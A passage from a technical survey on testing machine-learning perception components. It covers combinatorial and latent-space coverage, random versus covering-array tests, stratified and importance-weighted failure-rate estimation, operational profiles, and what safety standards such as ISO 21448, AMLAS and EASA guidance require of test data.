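Cody and colleagues tested the measure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images for each angle. Four features described every image: which digit it was, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and a "region". To get the regions, they trained a second network to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild the images from those lists, plotted the lists on a two-dimensional map, and cut the map into 25 squares.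 Four features form six pairs, and an image counted as uncovered if its values for at least one pair never occurred together among the upright digits.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
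| 90° | 17% | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

Images with an unfamiliar pair were clearly harder at every angle, so a tester with limited time can find failures faster among these uncovered images. But most of the errors were on covered images, whose pairs were all familiar. At 45 degrees, the network got about 4,240 covered images and about 1,380 uncovered ones wrong, so covered images accounted for three quarters of its errors. At 15 degrees, they accounted for over nine tenths.

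Rotation made the images hard, but the list of features didn't include it. Loops and ink hardly change when a digit turns, so only the region feature reflected rotation at all. In early trials without that feature, coverage had no correlation with accuracy. If the researchers had listed the angle, every rotated image would have counted as uncovered.

Cody and colleagues present the experiment as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who found no link between coverage and errors on natural images. But Li and colleagues studied a different kind of coverage, which counts patterns of activity inside a network. The rebuttal also depends on which set of images is checked against the other. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4 to 28 percent as accuracy fell. The share of rotated pairs missing from the training images, which would seem the more natural warning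 sign, stayed between 5 and 10 percent with no clear trend. It was 5 percent at 30 degrees, where accuracy was 75 percent, and 7 percent at 60 degrees, where accuracy was 27 percent. A low share of pairs missing from the training images therefore doesn't ensure that a component will work well on new data.

### Coverage without named features

The region feature came from a network rather than a person. CIT4DNN, the method in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), gets all its features from a network, so it needs no hand-written domain model. It uses a generative model that learns to convert each image into a short list of numbers and to turn such lists back into images. Each position in the list serves as a feature, and the space of all such lists is called the latent space.

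For the digits, each list has nine numbers. Training makes each number follow approximately a bell curve, which the researchers cut into 20 intervals of equal probability. There are up to 672,000 ways to choose three of the nine numbers and an interval for each. Software builds a covering array for these combinations and picks a point that fits each test, and the generative model turns each point into an image.

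Testers can also use the method to choose how rare the test images are, by restricting their distance from the centre of the latent space. Points farther from the centre represent less typical images. Dola and colleagues compared the most typical 99 percent of the distribution with an outer zone that holds about one image in 10,000. They counted a fault whenever two networks trained for the same task disagreed.

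| Data | Tests, typical / rare | Disagreement, typical | Disagreement, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 14,658 / 16,073 | 5% | 20% |
| Clothing | 17,777 / 18,366 | 24% | 27% |
| House numbers | 29,702 / 29,717 | 19% | 25% |
| Airport runways | 13,504 / 15,446 | 13% | 17% |
| Simulated driving | 26,028 / 26,071 | 6% | 6% |

The rare images caused more disagreement in four of the five cases, but the increase was large only for digits, and the driving images showed no increase. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error. The test records no fault when both networks miss the same pedestrian, and the networks may disagree about an image that shows nothing recognisable even though neither is at fault.

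Random sampling also covered every triple in the typical zone, using between 3.3 and 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN and taking at most 15 minutes. In the rare zone it did not reach full coverage. For digits, an hour of sampling produced 1.5 billion points, of which 158,000 lay in the zone, and these contained 88 percent of the triples. CIT4DNN covered all of them with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds. Much of the difference in time is avoidable, because a sampler could draw points directly at the required distance from the centre instead of discarding nearly all of them. The difference in coverage is more important, because ten times as many tests in the same zone still missed 12 percent of the triples. But the comparison measured only coverage and time, so it doesn't show which method found more faults for the same number of tests.

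The numbers in a latent space have no agreed meaning, so nobody can tell from a coverage report whether the tests included a child in fog. The generative model can also produce only images that resemble its training images. If it was trained on streets without wheelchair users, no values of those numbers will produce one. Its images may be a poor match even for ordinary scenes. Only 27 percent of the real driving images had a generated image close to them, compared with 75 percent of the digits.

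### Predicting the larger combinations

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of single conditions and pairs, and predicts the effects of larger combinations instead of testing them.

TestifAI alters existing images, for example by blurring or brightening them, at severities from 0 (no change) to 5. Three alterations give 6³ = 216 settings. One setting changes nothing, 15 use a single alteration, 75 use two and 125 use all three. TestifAI runs the 91 settings with at most two alterations and trains a random forest, a small statistical model, to predict accuracy for the other 125. It applies each of these 91 settings to many images, up to 12,630 in the largest test set, so each result is an estimated success rate rather than a single pass or failure.

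If the alterations acted independently, multiplying a network's accuracies under each one would give its accuracy under all of them. A network that is right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time under three separate alterations would be right 50.4 percent of the time under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The random forest is used for cases where the alterations interact. It can learn from the test results how pairs behave, but those results don't cover interactions that appear only when a third condition is present.

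Arif and colleagues tried this on digits, small photographs, objects in urban driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They also ran all 216 settings to check the predictions. Skipping the 125 three-way settings cut network runs by 58 percent, and also stopping each test once its result had settled cut them by up to 83 percent. Over 90 percent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but that figure includes the 91 settings used to train the model.

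The paper's summary gives a prediction error below 7 percent for averages over groups of settings. The error reached 10.9 percentage points in the hardest group, the 27 settings in which all three alterations have a severity of at least 3, none of which were in the model's training data. This group matters most for safety, because an error of that size could hide a serious weakness under the worst conditions.

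Starting with single alterations and pairs also worked better than choosing the same number of settings at random, both with three alterations and with four. Arif and colleagues advise running a few three-way tests where testers suspect effects that don't show up in pairs. They acknowledge that severe settings can make an image unrecognisable, and that testers then learn little about the network from a wrong answer.

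The approach suits blur, brightness and other changes that software can apply to an existing photograph at several strengths. It is much harder to use for clothing, age or posture, because a change such as turning an adult into a child requires generating part of the scene.

### How well random tests do

Building a covering array requires a domain model and software. Testers could instead use the same domain model and draw each feature's value at random, with all values of a feature equally likely. When images are drawn from the operational distribution, by contrast, fog may appear in one image in a hundred.

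Suppose every feature has v values. A random test contains a given t-way combination with probability 1/vᵗ, so vᵗ tests all miss it with probability

(1 − 1/vᵗ)^(vᵗ) < 1/e ≈ 0.37.

If each feature has v possible values, vᵗ random tests have at least a 63 percent chance of including a given combination of values for t features. No covering array can have fewer than vᵗ tests, because any t features have vᵗ combinations and each test contains only one of them.

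Most arrays are larger than that minimum, which improves the odds. The hand-built scheme for features with two values makes the effect visible.

| Tests in the array | Features it can cover | Chance that as many random tests contain a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 4 | 76% |
| 6 | 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 126 | 94% |

As features are added, the array grows because it has to cover more pairs, but a given pair is no harder to hit at random. In *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved that random testing becomes more effective as the number of features increases, approaching the effectiveness of combinatorial testing. They add that building an array for hundreds or thousands of features takes a lot of computing, so random testing may be the better choice for some large systems.

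Random tests also give some assurance about combinations of every size. A 21-test array for the Bosch scene is guaranteed to include every pair, but it has no stated probability of including the dark-clothed child in fog at night. Twenty-one random tests have a 49 percent chance of including that combination.

These results concern one given combination, and covering every combination is harder. With 126 two-valued features there are 31,500 pairs of values. Ten random tests will miss about 1,770 of them on average, whereas the array misses none. Random tests will probably include a single faulty pair if one exists, but they are not enough for a safety argument that has to state that every pair was tested.

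Constraints between features can also make some combinations much harder to reach at random. Arcuri and Briand warn that random testing can then do "arbitrarily worse" than combinatorial testing. For example, a test might use ten two-valued features for weather, light and road surface, and an eleventh that records whether the car is in a tunnel. Outside the tunnel all ten can vary freely, which gives 1,024 states. If the rules fix all ten inside the tunnel, it adds only one state. A covering array must include that state, which takes one test. Random draws from the 1,025 valid states need about 3,070 tests for a 95 percent chance of reaching it, and each further feature that the tunnel fixes roughly doubles that number.

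The choice between covering arrays and random sampling depends largely on how much time and money each test takes. PICT needed at most 11 seconds to generate any of the arrays in the Bosch street model, so computing time is not an obstacle at that size. If each test requires hiring a child actor and waiting for fog, reducing a hundred scenes to 21 saves a great deal. If a simulator can render a scene in a second, a few thousand random scenes may be just as good and will also include many larger combinations, provided testers handle the rare and constrained values separately.

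### The limits of full coverage

Coverage of 100 percent applies only to the listed features and the chosen t. If the list omits the important feature, a network can do badly even on familiar combinations, as the rotated digits show. There is also no established rule for choosing t, since the six-factor limit comes from ordinary software.

Testing one image per combination also has the same weakness as testing one example per class, because a single pass is weak evidence about other images of the same combination. Some pairs appear in more tests than others. In a set of 21 tests for the Bosch scene, fog with a child will occur about five times, but night with an icy road may occur only once.

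Repeating the array is a partial remedy. With 59 repetitions, every pair has at least 59 images, which gives a 95 percent chance of finding a failure in a pair that fails 5 percent of the time. This takes 59 × 21 = 1,239 images for pairs and 12,390 for four-way combinations. Each repetition should use different people and places and combine the other features differently, because 59 copies of nearly the same scene would reveal little more than one. Dola and colleagues get this variety easily by shuffling the columns of their array. All their features have the same 20 intervals, so a shuffled array still covers every combination. In an ordinary domain model, testers can instead swap the values within a column, as long as no exclusions prevent it.

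A failed test is harder to interpret for a learned component than for ordinary software. An image of the Bosch scene contains 45 pairs, any of which might have caused the failure. If a program has a fault that always occurs with a certain pair, testers can rule out every pair that also appears in a passing test, which usually leaves few possible causes. They can't do this for a learned component, because it may pass on one image and fail on the next with the same pair. They need several images with and without the suspected pair before they can identify the cause. Under full coverage, a pair that drivers meet every day also counts the same as one they meet once in ten years.

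The number of examples also matters in training. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that many faults in traditional software show up the first time the right combination occurs, whereas a model learns from repeated examples. A combination that occurs once in the training data may count as covered but have almost no influence on what the model learns. They therefore measure frequency coverage, which records how often each combination occurs. For example, two training sets can both contain every pair, even though foggy nights make up a tenth of the images in one and appear in only a single image in the other.

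In a pilot study on one public data set with several classical learning algorithms, Lanus and colleagues examined what happens when some combinations of features appear more often than others. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and standard methods for ranking how important each feature is to a model didn't predict which imbalances would matter. Adding more data didn't necessarily help, possibly because collecting more of the same kind preserves the imbalance. If 10 of 1,000 images show foggy nights, then 10,000 images from the same source will show about 100, which is still 1 percent. Results from such a small study may not carry over to a pedestrian detector, but they give developers a reason to count combinations before ordering more images.

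Filling the gaps also needs care. Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the more varied training set left 232 images uncovered instead of 1,337, and overall accuracy was about 85 percent instead of 73. But the second network was trained on more images, including some at 30 degrees, one of the test angles. In another experiment, they took the network trained on upright digits and trained it further on only rotated images with unfamiliar pairs. This brought no improvement. Mixing 50 or 100 of those images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Drawing additional images from the whole region of the map around the unfamiliar ones worked better, perhaps because this also included the more ordinary cases nearby.

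## Weighting tests by how often conditions occur

A test set can contain every pair of conditions and still give a badly wrong failure rate, because the share of failed tests depends on how often each condition appears in the set. Wiesbrock shows this with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs, and its supplier has promised 90 percent accuracy in Germany. Two testers each check the promise with 1,000 pictures.

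| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In the German ratio | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier meets the promised accuracy, although the second tester would reject it. Either tester could have calculated the correct accuracy by weighting the result for each species by how common it is: 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95 = 90.7. The first tester's estimate would be less certain, because the accuracy for dogs comes from only 100 pictures and could be off by 7 points either way.

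### Representativeness and completeness

A test set is complete if every relevant condition or combination in the domain model appears in it at least once. It is representative if the conditions appear in the same proportions as in the operational distribution. Both testers' sets are complete, since each contains both cats and dogs, but neither is representative.

A set can also be nearly representative without being complete. Suppose fog at night makes up 0.1 percent of driving. A set of 100 images that includes every other condition in about the right proportion but has no foggy nights understates their share by only 0.1 percentage points. Adding one image of a foggy night completes the set but makes foggy nights about ten times too common. A perfectly representative set would also be complete, but n images cannot reproduce a share smaller than 1/n.

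### The dispute over combinatorial test sets

Gladisch and colleagues use combinatorial testing to include every known, relevant effect in the test set. Wiesbrock, who accepts only a statistical evaluation, objects that the results of a combinatorial test set have no connection to the intended domain and are not valid without information about how often conditions occur.

His evidence includes an experiment by Wiesbrock and Großmann on CenterNet, an object detector trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They grouped the labels into persons, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories, selected images to cover all pairs, triples or four-way combinations of values, and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size. Selections that covered larger combinations resembled the whole collection less. Wiesbrock and Großmann concluded that a selection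 made to cover combinations will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024), in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems*, also found that the composition of the test data significantly influences the measured result.

As in the PETA experiment on pedestrian images, the test images came from the training data, so the result doesn't measure performance in use. The experiment also tests only the unweighted average. Wiesbrock describes how to convert existing results by assigning every test to its combination of conditions, comparing that combination's share of the tests with its share in operation, and reweighting. This works only if every combination that occurs with non-negligible probability has a test.

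A covering array rarely meets that requirement, and even when it does, the converted rate can be very imprecise. Suppose ten features each have an ordinary and a difficult value, and each difficult value occurs independently in 1 percent of driving but in half of the tests. Scenes with all ten ordinary values then make up 90 percent of driving but only one test in 1,024. A set of 1,000 tests contains about one such image, so a single result represents most of driving. If the failure rate were the same everywhere, the 1,000 reweighted tests would estimate it about as precisely as a single random image.

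Wiesbrock is therefore right about the failure rate, but an average isn't enough to judge whether a component is acceptable. In another of his examples, a system is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million on a railway track. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 1 in 10 billion and people with dark skin at a rate of 2 in 100 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately.

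Kuwajima and colleagues would write such requirements into the specification, with a separate target for each condition. In their example, a component must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles by day, and 85 percent of both at night. Testing against these targets requires enough images of each condition, however rare.

### Testing each stratum on purpose

Stratified testing can provide both the overall failure rate and a result for each important condition. Testers divide operation into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and decide how many tests each one gets. They then combine the results with operational weights:

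λ̂ = Σ W_h · k_h / n_h,

where W_h is the share of stratum h in operation, n_h the number of tests in it and k_h the number of failures. If the tests are independent random draws from within each stratum and the weights are correct, the estimate is unbiased and has the variance

Var(λ̂) = Σ W_h² · λ_h(1 − λ_h) / n_h,

where λ_h is the true failure rate in stratum h.

Suppose a rare stratum, such as fog at night, makes up 0.1 percent of encounters with pedestrians. Testers collect 300 images of it on purpose and 10,000 random images of everything else.

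| Stratum | Share of operation | Tests | Misses | Miss rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at night | 0.1% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.04% |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.00% |
| Total | 100% | 10,300 | 220 | | 1.04% |

Dividing 220 misses by 10,300 tests would give 2.14 percent, about twice the correct estimate. With the weights, the 95 percent interval for the overall rate runs from 0.84 to 1.23 percent, and the one for fog at night from about 34 to 46 percent.

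A random sample of 10,300 images would estimate the overall miss rate just as precisely, but it would contain only about ten images of fog at night. If the component missed four of those ten, its miss rate in fog at night could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. Collecting 300 such images by random sampling would require sampling 300,000 images on average.

If the component passes all 300 tests instead, its miss rate in fog at night is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. These conditions then add at most 1 miss per 100,000 encounters to the overall rate.

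The same correction works for single images. If testers draw image x with probability q(x) instead of its operational probability Op(x), they can estimate

λ̂ = (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · Op(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is importance weighting. In the example, a miss in fog at night counts about a thirtieth as much as any other miss, because the testers made that condition about thirty times too common relative to the rest. If they never draw some condition that occurs in use, so that q is zero there, the formula leaves its failures out and gives no warning.

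### How many tests each stratum should get

The simplest rule, proportional allocation, gives each stratum a number of tests proportional to its weight. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) repeats the textbook result that proportional allocation estimates an average at least as precisely as simple random sampling, because the mix of strata no longer varies by chance. The benefit depends on how much the strata differ. In the fog example, it would reduce the variance by only 1.5 percent, because the stratum with the high miss rate is so small.

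Measured gains vary widely too. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped test images by the model's own predicted chance of getting them right. Compared with random sampling, this stratification reduced the number of labels needed by about nine tenths on one image collection, four fifths on another and not at all on a third. Strata that predict failure well can save a lot of labelling, but they may not match any conditions a safety engineer would recognise.

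For the most precise overall rate, testers should use Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

n_h ∝ W_h · √(λ_h(1 − λ_h)).

A stratum gets more tests if it is common or if its results vary more. In the fog example, the rule gives fog at night about 50 of the 10,300 tests. That is five times its proportional share but only a sixth of the 300 that the testers used. The extra 250 tests hardly improve the overall rate, and their purpose is to give a usable result for the rare stratum. If testers want a reliable result for every important stratum, they have to set a minimum number of tests for each one first and apply Neyman's rule only to the rest. (Wiesbrock and Großmann print the rule without the square root, which would give fog at night about 240 tests.)

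When tests cost more in some strata than in others, testers divide each stratum's term by √c_h, where c_h is the cost of one test in stratum h. If a foggy night image costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary one, the ratio of foggy night tests to ordinary tests is a tenth of what it would be if the costs were equal.

The rule also depends on the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure, so testers usually start with a small pilot to estimate them. A stratum with a 5 percent failure rate has a 60 percent chance of passing all ten pilot tests. A tester who puts the observed rate of zero into the formula would give that stratum no more tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann avoid this by never setting the estimate below 1/(n_h + 1).

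*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) chooses the stratum for each new test by drawing a plausible variance for every stratum, from a wider range for those with few tests, and picking the stratum where one more test would help most. On a collection of online comments, its error was within about 8 percent of the error achievable if the variances were known exactly, and 7 to 14 percent lower than with equal numbers of tests per stratum. Rules that relied on the pilot results could be more than ten times worse when the pilot was small.

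DeepEST, the method in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), searches a set of operational data for images on which a network is likely to fail, and corrects for this selection when it estimates accuracy. In tests with four networks and three datasets, it gave accurate estimates and generally found many more errors than existing sampling methods. Like PromptAttack, it can't find failures in conditions missing from the data.

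### Probabilistically extended ontologies

All these methods need operational weights. Wiesbrock proposes to get them from a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON). An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and their relations, and a PEON adds a probability for every combination of values.

Modellers first enter the frequency of each value, one feature at a time. For example, each season gets 25 percent, and the annual frequency of fog comes from a weather service. For some features, the software can calculate the frequencies with a formula. Wind speeds in Germany follow a known family of curves, so it needs only a few parameters to calculate the share of strong wind.

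The modellers then state how features depend on one another. A dependency can be a strict rule, such as no snow when it is warm, or a tendency, such as higher temperatures around midday. For a tendency, they draw a curve and set a noise level that controls how closely the values follow it.

Next, algorithms search for a joint distribution that keeps each single-feature frequency and fits the stated dependencies as well as possible. Suppose it snows 5 percent of the time and is warm 60 percent of the time. If the two were independent, it would be both snowy and warm 3 percent of the time. The rule against warm snow changes the shares as follows.

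| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

With two values per feature, only this solution satisfies the rule and the totals. With more values, there are usually many solutions, and the software picks the one closest on average to the stated curve, then blurs it according to the noise level.

The software uses these joint distributions to calculate a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each feature's probabilities depend on the values of the features that point to it. In the example, the probability of snow is 5/40, or 12.5 percent, when it is cold and zero when it is warm. Writing such a network by hand is impractical for a large domain, because a feature that depends on five others with four values each needs a table with 1,024 rows. In Wiesbrock's method, modellers can change a frequency or split a value,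 and the software recalculates the tables.

To produce a test, the software draws a value for each feature in turn, starting with those that depend on no other feature. It then replaces each value with a concrete number. For example, "fast" might stand for 50 to 150 km/h and become 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the result into an image.

The number of tests depends on the required failure rate p₀, the rate p that the developer expects the component to achieve, and two permitted risks of error:

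n ≥ (z₁₋α√(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

Here α is the risk of rejecting a component whose true rate is p, β is the risk of accepting one whose rate is p₀, and the z values come from the normal distribution. Wiesbrock suggests setting p to half of p₀. With both risks at 5 percent and a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, testing can stop after about 31,500 tests. A limit of 1 in a million requires 31.5 million tests, and the limit of 1 in 100 million for each skin colour requires about 3 billion per group. A PEON supplies tests in the right proportions but doesn't reduce how many are needed, so Wiesbrock recommends combining it with simulation.

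### The train model

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic train operation. His model includes the weather, a track of three to seven sections, signals, stations, woods and two roads that cross the line. Urban lines make up 10 percent of routes and freight lines 40 percent. High-speed lines tend to have longer, straighter sections. The software can draw a complete scene from the model, including a moving train and two cars.

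Several of the distributions are placeholders. The number of track sections, the choice of signals and the behaviour of the cars all follow uniform distributions. The cars don't slow down as they approach the crossing. Wiesbrock leaves it to the reader to add pedestrians, so the model has no people on the track, although it is meant for testing obstacle detection.

Wiesbrock did not evaluate a trained detector on this model, and he names a concrete AI test, with a comparison against conventional methods, as the next step. He mentions that an earlier research project turned test cases from a rudimentary railway model into simulated scenes for an object detector, but he gives no results. The published evidence from trained networks still consists of the 2024 experiments on photographs. The train model shows that people can write and sample a description of this size, but no one has tested whether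 its weights predict a detector's failure rate in operation.

### Errors in the weights

Reliability engineers call the operational distribution an operational profile, an idea Zhao and colleagues trace to a 1993 paper by Musa. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) stresses that an operational profile for an autonomous vehicle must include probabilities within the vehicle's operational design domain, not just a list of possible scenarios. It cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. If nine tenths of the questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 87 percent. If the proportions are reversed, it is 59 percent. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the evaluation, because nobody had measured what users ask.

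For a perception component, the effect of a wrong weight depends on how much the strata differ. If testers set the weight of a rare stratum too high by δ, the estimated failure rate rises by

δ · (λ_rare − λ_rest).

The table applies this to two components that both miss 40 percent of pedestrians in fog at night. They differ only in how well they do in other conditions.

| Assumed weight of fog at night | Overall rate if the component misses 1% elsewhere | Overall rate if it misses 0.01% elsewhere |
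|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.02% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 1.04% | 0.05% |
| 0.2% | 1.08% | 0.09% |

The weight hardly changes the first component's overall failure rate. The second component's rate triples between the lowest and highest weight, because most of its misses occur in fog at night. As a component gets better at ordinary scenes, its estimated failure rate depends more on the weights of the rare ones.

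The weight for a rare condition can be very uncertain, even when it is estimated from a large log. If a log of 10,000 encounters contains ten in fog at night, the 95 percent interval for the true share runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Adding test images of fog at night would not narrow this interval. Estimating the share to within about 20 percent of its value would take about 96 encounters in fog at night, which at the observed rate means logging about 96,000 encounters in total.

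Measuring the weights can take up part of the effort that stratified testing saves. This work is usually easier, since people only have to record the conditions and don't have to mark every object. Weather records can provide the frequency of fog at night without any images, but not the frequency of dark-clothed children in that fog.

The PEON algorithms don't remove this uncertainty, because they fill in missing joint frequencies by a rule. For classes of visibility, Wiesbrock's noise term falls off as exp(−βd²), where d is the number of steps between two classes and the modeller chooses β. Clear and foggy are three steps apart, so halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises their noise term about ninetyfold, before the software adjusts it to fit the single-feature frequencies. The choice of β can therefore greatly change the weight of a rare combination while barely affecting the common ones.

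*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) instead estimates the profile from operational data, by fitting a smooth probability density to the collected inputs. Where there are few or no examples, the estimate depends on the method's settings as well as the data.

Carrying the uncertainty about each stratum's share into the final result is safer than using the observed share alone. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language-model agents, does this with an imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M logged inputs belong to a stratum, its share ranges from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s expresses how cautious the assessor wants to be. With s = 2, a condition that never appears in 1,000 inputs gets a share between 0 and 0.2 percent. If the component always fails in that condition, the upper end adds 2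 failures in 1,000, while the observed share of zero would add none.

The log must also contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can fail either by intervening needlessly in a car's planned movement or by missing a danger. They show that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

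### Differences inside a stratum and changes over time

Wiesbrock's method assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout each group of conditions. Stratified estimation doesn't need this assumption if testers draw images at random from the real scenes in each group, because the images then contain the right mix of easy and hard cases. The assumption matters when people stage scenes or a simulator generates them.

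Suppose a tenth of pedestrians in fog at night wear dark clothes, and the component misses 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the others. The true miss rate in this stratum is 13.5 percent. If half of the staged pedestrians wear dark clothes, the measured rate will be about 47.5 percent, and weighting fog at night correctly won't remove the error. Testers can split the stratum by clothing, but then they need another weight and more tests. Giving 300 tests to each of the 11,520 states in the Bosch street model would take about 3.5 million tests.

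Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly carry out such a division systematically, but argues that any approximation of the population is better than none. His own example of cats and dogs contradicts this. Weighting the two species equally, with no information about Germany, gives an accuracy of 90 percent, only 0.7 points from the true figure. Using the first tester's mix as a model of the population gives a figure that is 3.3 points off. A rough model helps if it is closer to reality than equal weights are, and testers have to check that against real data.

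The operational distribution also changes, for example when a fleet expands into a new city. With stratified results, testers can keep the failure rate for each stratum and change only the weights, without running new tests. If fog at night becomes five times as common, the overall miss rate of the component that misses 0.01 percent of pedestrians in other conditions rises from 0.05 percent to 0.21 percent. This calculation works only if the scenes inside each stratum stay the same. Reweighting can't account for road users such as electric scooters if the original tests had none. It also can't make old results apply to a new version of the software, which may fail in different places. Salako and Muhammad's example of a fixed set of operating conditions therefore specifies the software version along with the road, the weather and the speed.

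## What safety standards and safety cases ask of test data

Developers who have chosen their combinations, weights and numbers of images still have to convince someone else that their tests are good enough. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and regulators specify which properties of the test data the argument must address, but they give far less guidance on how much data is enough.

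### What the documents require

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car is broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly, but the detector it feeds may never have learned to find people in fog. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and then search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. The search ends when the estimated chance of meeting another hazardous scenario is small enough. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) observes that the standard requires test data to be a good approximation of the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting it.

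ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and defines a separate life cycle for data sets. Developers derive data requirements from the safety requirements, analyse how gaps in the data could lead to a hazard, and check the finished set. They must set and justify the targets themselves.

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a six-stage method from the University of York. Developers work from the safety requirements of the whole system to tests of the component inside it, producing 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS requires that the final test images have had no influence on training. It provides patterns for the safety argument, but developers have to decide which conditions the data must include.

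Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, is the most explicit about coverage. Its objective DM-08 contains the completeness and representativeness requirement quoted earlier. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA also anticipates, elsewhere in the same guidance, statistical checks that the data follow a prescribed distribution, and coverage of pairs of ODD parameters. The paper adds that EASA sets no numerical threshold for representativeness. In a 2023 joint study by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, the completeness check covered only two features, mission type and operating environment, and the assessors judged the result by eye.

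This guidance comes from the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in 2024, which EASA is using as the basis for formal rules. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* dates the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, to 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for separate fields of aviation. EASA has also invited comments on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds other kinds of AI such as reinforcement learning. Stefani and colleagues were still using the second issue in August 2026.

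### SMIRK: from hazard to data requirement

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to demonstrate a complete AMLAS safety case, which they present in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a monitor called the safety cage rejects images that differ too much from the training data. The car brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the image.

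SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes for no reason, which they call ghost braking, the driver cannot counteract it. Each hazard leads to its own requirements, data and results.

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at most 7% of people missed within 50 m | at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m |
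| Data | eight human figures | five basic shapes, such as cubes and cones |
| Final test, network alone | 0.18% | 0.21% |
| Final test, with safety cage | 3.2% | 0.015% |

The network alone failed the second requirement, but adding the safety cage brought the result well below the limit. The cage also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres about 14-fold, from 210 to 2,972, though the system still met the 7 percent limit. The final test used 208,884 images that a separate team had kept out of development.

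The limits have a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took a related target, 93 percent detection within 80 metres, from an example in AMLAS and confirmed in trials that SMIRK could reach it. They did not calculate any of these limits from an acceptable number of accidents.

### Whether the requirements reach combinations

SMIRK's data requirements cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The introduction to the completeness requirements calls combinations of features particularly important, but most of them address one feature at a time. The data must include all types of pedestrian in the ODD, all angles from which the camera can see an upright person, all distances from 10 to 100 metres, and speeds from standing still to running. A data set could meet all of these requirements without including an image of a child running at 10 metres.

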